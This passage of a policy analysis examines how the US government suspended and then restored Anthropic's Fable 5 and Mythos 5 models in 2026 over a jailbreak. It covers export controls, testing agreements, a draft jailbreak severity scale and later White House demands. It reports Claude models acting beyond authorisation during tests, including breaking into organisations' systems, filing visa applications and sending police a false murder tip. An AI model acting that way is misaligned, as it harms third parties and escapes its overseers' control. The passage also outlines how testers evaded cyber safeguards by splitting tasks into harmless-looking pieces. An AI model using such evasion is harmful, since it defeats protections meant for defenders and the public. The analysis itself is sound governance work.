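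Some of the evidence supports Sacks. The government had allowed the release, lifted the controls once Anthropic changed its safeguards, and also had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6. But officials' own remarks suggest that personal relations mattered. One source told Axios that if perfect safeguards proved impossible, the answer might simply be a change of attitude at Anthropic. There is no good evidence that the jailbreak was a pretext, but a company on better terms with the White House might well have been given more time.

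Anthropic and Warner objected to how the government had used its power, not to the power itself. Anthropic said in its statement that it supported a power to block unsafe deployments under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and Warner accepted that restricting exports of frontier models may sometimes be right.

### What part did the testing agreement play?

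On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions. The letter, Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), asked for a reply by 26 June. Neither the department nor the members appear to have published one. Kessler's testimony in July is the closest thing to a reply, and press reports supply some of the missing information.

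| What the members asked | Nearest public answer |
|---|---|
| Which technical evaluations lay behind the decision, and who took part in them | Kessler cited the government's own evaluation of the risks and said that assessment belongs to CAISI, but identified no report |
| Whether other public models have the same capability | No, according to an official quoted by Axios; yes for everything in the Amazon report, according to Anthropic |
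| When and how the government first raised concerns about this model | By telephone on 12 June, either early in the day or at 1 pm |
| Whether it first asked for a voluntary pause or fix, and shared its evidence | It asked for the models to come down; Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
| What would restore access, and who decides | No published criteria; Lutnick signed both letters, and the Pentagon and NSA also had to approve Fable 5 |

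#### The decision

Kessler told the hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handles assessments and cited CAISI. This is the only official statement that connects CAISI to the decision, and it is weak evidence because he did not say that CAISI had assessed this model before the letter went out.

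CAISI had little time to do so, since only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and Lutnick's letter. It could have read a short paper in that time or passed on what it already knew from pre-release testing. It may also have played no part.

The tests before release did not protect Anthropic either. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment of Fable 5. Officials have not confirmed this, and an approval would have had no legal effect, since the executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary process. Officials could also reasonably have changed their minds when new evidence arrived. It is harder to explain why they did not first ask the people who had tested the safeguards how much the new evidence mattered or, if they did, why nobody has said so.

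#### The notice

Anthropic heard about the flaw from Amazon and about the government's concern from senior officials by phone. Engineers at Anthropic and CAISI had worked together on jailbreaks for more than a year, sometimes in daily contact, but no public account mentions anyone using those contacts on 11 or 12 June.

The usual process for repairing a safeguard seems to have started and then been superseded. Amazon reported a weakness and Anthropic judged it minor, as developers are free to do, but the government disagreed. Anthropic could still have judged the weakness minor if CAISI had sent the same report through its ordinary channel.

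Anthropic received a restriction request before the restriction order, but the request came from outside the testing relationship. It set a deadline, and the reported accounts mention no written evidence and no way to restore service. The letter came about four hours and twenty minutes after the 1 pm call, so Anthropic had more than the 90 minutes, though perhaps not enough time to check a technical claim it had not seen in full.

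What followed this request will give future requests more weight. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime."

#### The remedy

CAISI's role is much clearer in the repair. Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report, and reported that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Johnson gives the figure as 99.9%, which does not match the company's post. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique, so it does not show how often the safeguards would stop a different jailbreak.

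Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published the test, so outsiders cannot see how many attacks it tried or how much better the new version did. If the report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that another part of the same department had treated as inadequate. But they may have reached that view only during the suspension, and strong safeguards could still have had one weakness that officials wanted fixed.

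The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that removing the behaviour described in the report would make the model worse at fixing bugs, and later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for hindering defenders.

The security gain from this repair looks small. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. An attacker who used Amazon's method after 1 July would probably have got much the same answer from the older model. But the classifier keeps that attacker away from the stronger model, which matters if the method could have been developed into something worse.

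## The commitments that ended the suspension

Anthropic's new classifier dealt with one jailbreak. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June 2026, he also listed promises the company had made about handling future dangers, and Anthropic published a longer set the same day. These are probably the most specific public promises any developer has made to the US government about deployed models. They cover finding and reporting problems in some detail, but they do not oblige Anthropic to take a model down.

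### Lutnick's conditions

Lutnick addressed his letter to Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's negotiators. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports from a copy seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

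Only the second promise appeared in the 26 June letter that let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Lutnick therefore seems to have asked for more before Fable 5 could go back on general sale. Both of the additional promises apply to models in service.

The term "malicious activity" is very broad. It could mean a foreign intelligence service attacking a bank or someone drafting a phishing email, and Anthropic could hardly report every phishing email. Spencer Fane, a US law firm, writes in its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the specific terms remain undisclosed. A fuller document may define them.

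### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic made four commitments of its own, which mix work before and after release.

| Commitment | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Government access and evaluation | Early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Nothing specific |
| Sharing information on safeguards | Nothing specific | Investigate and report significant jailbreaks and misuse, share new safeguards for testing, send threat reports before publication, and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
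| Joint research | Staff, computing power and expertise in attacking models | The same resources could help here |
| Common industry standard | A voluntary standard for security and evaluation | The standard could also cover released models |

The second commitment contains nearly everything definite about deployed models. Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, to be scaled up as it and its partners finished a framework for judging jailbreaks. Some of the commitments may therefore depend on that unfinished framework.

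### Noticing a jailbreak

Anthropic opened a programme for reporting ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for such reports around the clock. Someone should therefore see a report that arrives at night or on a weekend, which no published testing agreement guarantees. But Anthropic did not say whether this team can change a live classifier without first reaching an executive, or whether government officials can call it directly.

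Developers have not always handled outside reports well. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave draws on the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He writes that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and do not guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers he found with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

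Attackers don't report their jailbreaks, so Anthropic also has to look for misuse in its own traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the company has used since June. After each answer, an automatic instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation in a short note covering whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it.

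On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Even that rate would produce many false alarms on a busy service, so the ranking by urgency is essential. The comparison also can't reveal misuse that both systems missed. A jailbreak that gets Claude to help might also cause it to classify the conversation as harmless.

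### Scoring it

In June the government and Anthropic had no common way to describe how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

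An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
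- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. The assessor might raise it because a single output is very dangerous (for example, a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software), because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

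The two cases below are invented illustrations and not examples that Anthropic has scored.

| | Illustration: mild | Illustration: severe |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak does | Gets the model to point out an old, well-known flaw in a web library | Gets the model to write working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many kinds of software |
| Capability gain | 0, because free scanners find the same flaw | 4, because even experts work much faster |
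| Breadth | Not scored | Top score, because it works on many targets |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Top score, because pasting in one prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Top score, because the prompt is on a public forum |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

If a government tester had found the severe jailbreak and reported it in confidence, its discoverability score would be 0 and its provisional total would be lower. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but findings from institutes therefore tend to start with a low discoverability score. If a criminal later found the same technique independently, the score would be out of date, and nobody at the company might know.

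Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Likewise, as open-weight models improve, jailbreaks of closed models become less severe even if the closed models' safeguards don't get any better. This fairly measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, but it may not reassure officials much if they have to deal with the resulting attacks.

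Anthropic has an interest in measuring severity this way. The jailbreak behind the Amazon findings would probably score at or near the bottom of the scale, because weaker models could reproduce those findings. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still reasonable, but the scale has no axis for what an attacker might obtain next. An assessor could account for that only by raising the final level.

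*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a similar test but adds a useful criterion, which is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer, throughout a conversation, or during a long task that the model carries out by itself. This distinction mattered for Fable 5. According to the model's documentation, which the commentary cites, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agentic work.

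CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA assess severity, whereas Anthropic would assess reports about its own product. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Outsiders can often score a software flaw by examining the program, but a jailbreak's capability gain is harder to score without knowing what the model could do with its safeguards off. Government institutes sometimes have that knowledge, so they could check a developer's score, but Anthropic's draft has no procedure for settling a disagreement.

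### Telling the government

Anthropic promised to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. It did not name the counterparts, set a deadline, or say what level on the scale counts as significant. It had been dealing with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several security agencies, so an employee trying to comply might not know which to notify first.

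Lutnick's condition also differs from this promise in scope. It covers malicious activity, including a criminal's use of Claude without a jailbreak. A well-meaning researcher's discovery of a jailbreak is not malicious activity, so it falls only under Anthropic's promise, and only if the company considers it significant.

The Amazon report might have fallen outside both commitments, because Amazon's researchers weren't malicious and Anthropic considered their finding minor. If the same thing happened again, Anthropic could arguably keep its promises without telling the government, and officials could again hear about the jailbreak from someone else. The company would probably report it anyway, given what happened last time.

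The other reporting promises are less relevant to a faulty safeguard. Advance copies of Anthropic's threat reports would show officials how attackers use its models. The clearinghouse deals with software vulnerabilities, presumably including those Claude finds in other people's programs.

### Repairing and retesting

For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Almost any developer would act at that point. For less serious jailbreaks, Anthropic promised only to use the scale to guide its response.

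The promise takes effect only after confirmation, for which Anthropic set no deadline. Anthropic also did not define a preliminary mitigation. The obvious choice is to tighten the existing classifiers, which might be quicker than training a new one. Anthropic did not commit to suspending a model, even in the worst class. CNAS, by contrast, lists cutting off public access as a possible response, along with patching the jailbreak and limiting access to users with verified identities.

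Anthropic also promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing, as it had with CAISI in June. But it did not promise to wait for the results before relying on a repair, and the government did not publicly commit to a deadline for the tests.

The scale was in use by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. One outside tester, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to jailbreak Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

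However, in four sessions the testers obtained a working exploit by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean the capability gain was small. But the system card reports no test of this, so the judgement about severity still rests partly on Anthropic's word.

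### How binding are the promises?

The promises are in a letter and a company post, neither of which looks much like a contract. A court seems unlikely to order Anthropic to staff its night team because of them. The pressure to keep the promises comes from the letter's last paragraph, quoted by Spencer Fane, in which Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider and bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

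With the second condition, which was not in the quoted reservation of 26 June, the department mainly warned Anthropic that officials would treat a broken promise as a reason to act. The condition adds less than it seems to, because "should circumstances change" is broad enough to cover a new jailbreak or a new view of an old one. Anthropic could therefore keep every promise and still face controls again. The letter also gave the department no power that it lacked on 12 June, and lawyers' doubts about the first order would apply to a second.

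A developer that withdraws from a memorandum risks only some bad publicity and the loss of the government's expertise. Anthropic could lose the ability to sell its best model if it broke its June promises, so it is under much more pressure to keep them. The government gave up very little in return. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing the controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

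*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds a commercial reason for Anthropic to comply. The company had recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. The risk that officials might switch off its main product could deter new shareholders, even if the threat had a weak legal basis.

But the only penalty in the letter is a licence requirement, and last time that cut off every user. Officials are unlikely to impose it again over a jailbreak Anthropic reported three days late or a threat report it forgot to send before publication. The threat is therefore most credible for a flagrant breach, such as hiding a serious attack. It is much less credible for the routine duties that make up most of the list, for which a smaller penalty would be easier to use.

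The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes the conditions as requirements for getting the model back online. Spencer Fane called the result a ceasefire, not a peace treaty, and Bove called it a fragile truce. These descriptions seem right, because Lutnick and Anthropic settled their own dispute without agreeing on when the government may restrict a model or what evidence it needs. Customers got no protection either, and Spencer Fane advised companies to address the risk of another shutdown in their contracts. Anthropic wanted the arrangement to lead to regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

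### What has happened since July

There is no public sign that the Commerce Department has brought the controls back, even though Anthropic has notably changed what it allows. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer, but it still blocks searches in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers. Gray Swan, another outside tester, got it to write inputs demonstrating some of the flaws, which Anthropic's policy permits.

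In June, Amazon's researchers needed a workaround to get broadly similar help from Fable 5. By September, Anthropic was openly offering much of it in a model with stronger underlying cyber abilities. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said whether the government agreed to this under the promise to cooperate on protocols for future models or Anthropic decided alone.

Anthropic does not appear to have finished the severity scale. On 22 November it still described the scale on its page as an early draft and asked for comments. The company uses the scale in its own documents, but there is no public sign that Amazon, Microsoft or Google has adopted it for its models, or that the government has agreed to use it when deciding whether to act.

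No other developer has publicly accepted the same duties. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but that only restricted who could use the model and created no duty to report problems later. On 23 July, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, was still calling for industry-wide standards (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). The administration's August framework is voluntary, and the parts Fortune (2026) reported concern access before release. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House shared the details only with participating companies, so other developers may have accepted duties that aren't public.

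No one has published a notice under Anthropic's commitments either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from 30 July, comes closest. It disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic presented this as the result of a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, not as a report it owed the government. It is also unclear whether a model's unauthorised actions during a test count as "malicious activity" when no user intended harm.

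Anthropic may have sent notices in confidence, and it has certainly had misuse to report. Zhang and colleagues wrote in October that self-assessment had uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. They did not say whether the company had told the government.

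## Which part of government makes the request

Anthropic promised in June to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, but it did not name them. The obvious counterpart is CAISI, which the Commerce Department has made industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. But in each reported case of the government asking a developer to hold back a model, the request came from officials outside CAISI, often in the White House.

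Two White House offices come up repeatedly. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science. Both are policy offices and do not test models or regulate companies.

| Date (2026) | What officials wanted | Who asked | Model already in service? | CAISI's reported part |
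|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic to cut off a telecoms company | Unnamed officials; the White House later described a threat | Yes, for invited customers | None |
| 12 June | Anthropic to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Senior officials by telephone, then the commerce secretary by letter | Yes | Tested the repair; no confirmed part in the decision |
| June | OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | ONCD and OSTP | No | Tested the model before its wide release |
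| September | OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI for a time | ONCD | No | None |
| 9 October | All developers to report and remedy incidents | A new White House task force | Either | None |

Only the telecoms request and the Fable 5 order concerned restricting a model that customers were already using. In both cases officials could fall back on export controls.

### Executive Order 14409

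Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government moved against Anthropic. An executive order instructs federal agencies and normally cannot create new duties for private companies by itself. The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for new models.

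The benchmark measures how good a model is at cyber operations. Agencies had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. Nobody from the Commerce Department is on that list. Because the process is classified, a developer may be unable to predict whether its next model will qualify, although officials can share their assessments.

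Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer that planned to give a model to selected banks on 31 May could give officials access from 1 May. Trump set no limit on how long the banks could then have the model before the public.

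The order does not name CAISI, the government's main testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work and consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. This gives Commerce a minor role, though CAISI has done some of the testing in practice.

Trump also tried to reassure developers by stating that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause stops agencies from treating that one section as a source of licensing power, but it is not a general ban on licensing, as White House officials have claimed. It does not affect powers that Congress granted elsewhere, such as the export controls that Lutnick used on 12 June. It also covers only the development, publication, release and distribution of "new"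 models, so it may not protect one already on sale. Developers could not sue to enforce the clause, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

Very little in the order applies to a model after release. The benchmark is for "AI models" in general, so the NSA could presumably test a model in service and decide that it was covered. That decision would have no effect, because the early access and the choice of partners both come before release. In other sections, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These measures deal with criminals and with flaws in other people's software. He also wanted officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models for their own defence, which would widen access to the models rather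 than restrict it.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. The following Tuesday, administration officials met technology leaders to finalise the review process, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The article said it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details or how anyone would enforce them. The White House has not published them, and it withheld the framework when Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

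Officials told the companies that the government would review only closed models, meaning those whose developers keep control of them. giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to people familiar with the meeting, who spoke anonymously because the discussions were private. American developers of open models, such as Meta and Nvidia, would therefore be exempt.

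This is an odd choice if the aim is to prevent harm, because a review before release is the only good chance to act on an open model. Officials may have reasoned that the best open models come from China, whose developers would not take part anyway, and that reviewing only American models would put American developers at a disadvantage. Open models have also lagged behind closed ones, so officials will usually have already seen closed models with the same hacking ability. Both arguments would be weak if an American company released an open model that was ahead of the others.

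None of the reporting on the framework describes a procedure for models already in service, and most of the records the White House withheld concern early access. The framework's text could still contain such a procedure, which the participating companies would know about but their customers would not.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI received its request before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that ONCD and OSTP asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer in advance to restrict a launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government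 had tested and approved it.

OpenAI launched the model two days later for about 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that in practice it sent officials a list of names and they gave feedback, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

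OpenAI described the arrangement in milder terms. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that it was starting with a small group "at their request", meaning the government's, and that it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. It did not mention approval. It objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default" because this would keep the best tools from users, businesses and people defending networks. But it wrote that it had agreed because this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

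CAISI took part as a tester. It ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would make the model generally available two days later. The restriction had lasted 13 days.

Axios' source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disagreed, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official seems legally correct, since nobody had issued an order, but the statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for every relevant part of government to approve the model. Lutnick had signed the letter that took Anthropic's best models off the market less than two weeks before he spoke to Altman,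 so OpenAI could easily guess that a refusal might lead to similar action.

OpenAI had also been showing the model to officials for about a month and working with them on its release since before the action against Anthropic. The company would probably have staggered the launch to some extent anyway. The clearest sign of government pressure is the customer-by-customer approval, which OpenAI had not anticipated.

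Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan described the practice as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball called it "informal" and said it lacked consistent rules. Officials published no criteria for choosing the 20 companies and offered no appeal, so a company left off the list could not find out why, even if a competitor was on it. The practice seems to have continued after the preview. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported on 18 July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

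This case is good evidence that a developer will accept a costly request without a public order, and that the request can come from offices with no regulatory powers. It is much weaker evidence about requests that affect a model already in service. OpenAI limited the launch of a model the public had never had, so no customer's product stopped working, and the company could expect to recover most of the delayed sales. When officials asked Anthropic on 12 June to withdraw models already in use, it did not comply until it received an order.

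### British access to new models

In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported that the request came from ONCD, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

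The same official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the release of Fable 5 in June, when UK AISI tried to break the safeguards before launch, unless the American testers had gone first. The policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and announced that the model was available only to some American organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether it withheld anything. Complying would not break either company's memorandum with Britain, because both memoranda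 are voluntary and neither expressly promises access before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The public learned of both the request and the reversal from newspapers, and no document setting out either has appeared. By 1 December UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI was giving the institute privileged access by then, but the test results do not show when that access began.

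The September request is a poor guide to how a developer would respond to a warning, because it concerned the order in which two governments test a model, not a danger in a particular model. But it could easily have affected models in service. If UK AISI first sees a model after release, it will find any flaws while customers are using the product. A repair that might have delayed a launch by a week would then have to happen on a live service, possibly while attackers look for the same flaw. Delaying British tests therefore makes it more likely that someone will need an emergency procedure.

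### The October demand for incident reports

The nearest thing to a government rule for released models came from a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. On 29 September, Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies, and six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump then announced the Force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the administration's "AI czar". The Force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and a Pentagon undersecretary.

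It issued its first demand within days. Anthropic had discovered in late September that its models had misused government and other systems. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. On 9 October the company told the Force about the incidents.

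The Force replied the same day with a statement to the whole industry, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Force wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and put "concrete safeguards" in place to prevent a recurrence. It added that "this notification and remediation process is not optional."

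The incidents happened during testing, but the demand is not limited to unreleased models. It therefore covers models in service, which no provision of Executive Order 14409 clearly does. The demand may also be broader than the government's own guidance on agents, which counts an action as an incident only if nobody instructed it. The Force did not define "incident," so a criminal's successful jailbreak could qualify.

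However, the Force did not cite a law that makes reporting compulsory, and Curi and colleagues noted that it left the penalties for not reporting unclear. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the September accord, and told companies to "honor their obligations". That accord is voluntary, so it is a weak basis for a compulsory duty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The demand may have that effect even without a legal basis, because officials have other ways to hurt a company that ignores them. But the Force asked for reports and repairs, not restrictions, so a developer could comply fully by disclosing an incident, compensating the victims and improving a classifier, without taking the model offline.

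The demand also makes it a little clearer whom a developer should tell about an incident, which now seems to be the Force and anyone affected. The Force's statement gave CAISI no role. CISA, which normally handles federal warnings about cyberattacks and helped lead the work under the June order, has no visible part in the Force either, as *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out. The arrangement may not last, because the Force was only starting work in mid-October and its 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) would run out in about February 2027.

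### How independent is CAISI?

When CAISI talks to a developer, it is becoming harder to tell whom it represents. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in October. If they accepted, the heads of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 were also helping to run the centre that tested it.

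The Information also reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

The Associated Press gave a similar account on 8 November. Two former officials told it that the White House connection was informal and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to an office there, which the AP did not name. The Information had relied on serving officials, including one in the White House who defended the change, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the White House has taken more control. It is less clear what happens if the White House disagrees with the Commerce Department, which still formally runs the centre and signed the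 agreements with developers.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reports that the department hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since been acting director. A developer's chief executive with an urgent problem might reasonably call Cairncross instead of CAISI.

The centre still issues general guidance but no longer publishes its results. Officials had reportedly told it by June to stop publishing its findings, and in August Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. Without published results, outsiders cannot check whether a request to a developer is based on a test. The public knows that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 only because an anonymous source told a reporter, and it does not know the results.

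Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public's interest. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it badly needs. No official is publicly known to have changed a test result, but the centre no longer publishes its results, so an outsider would be unlikely to notice if one did.

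The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI's risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

### Informal demands with a penalty behind them

Who makes a request matters because some officials can punish a refusal. A developer can argue about the evidence if a CAISI engineer asks for a tighter classifier, but if the commerce secretary makes the same request, the developer also has to consider that the secretary can sign an export order the same day.

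In their letter of 3 August, the five Democratic senators asked how officials record informal demands of this kind and cited three laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government documents, but only those that exist. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep records of their decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act sets rules for how agencies make decisions and lets companies challenge many of them in court, though usually only final ones. A telephone call giving a company 90 minutes to withdraw a product might leave no document to release and no final decision to challenge.

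The senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns in June, but complained that companies could not plan around secret standards and might turn to Chinese models that no American official can switch off. They cited a Chinese developer whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. One share price is weak evidence, but press reports of customers hurrying to Chinese models that month also support their point.

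They also wanted to know how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw a developer can fix, and both from an ability too dangerous to leave available to the public. The argument over Fable 5 centered on this distinction, and the government has still not published a way to make it.

The senators sent the letter to the secretaries of state, treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, and to Kratsios and Cairncross. They asked about CAISI's role but did not write to anyone there. They seem to have been as unsure as the developers about who was in charge.

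They asked for an answer within 30 days, and none of the six appears to have given one publicly. The closest things to an answer are two remarks from July, which suggest different answers. The White House official told Axios that release decisions belong entirely to the companies. Kessler, the head of BIS, warned the House hearing about the tools his bureau could use. A developer deciding whether to refuse a request would be wise to give more weight to Kessler's remark, because his bureau can impose the penalty.

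## What an emergency term would need, and whether testers should carry it

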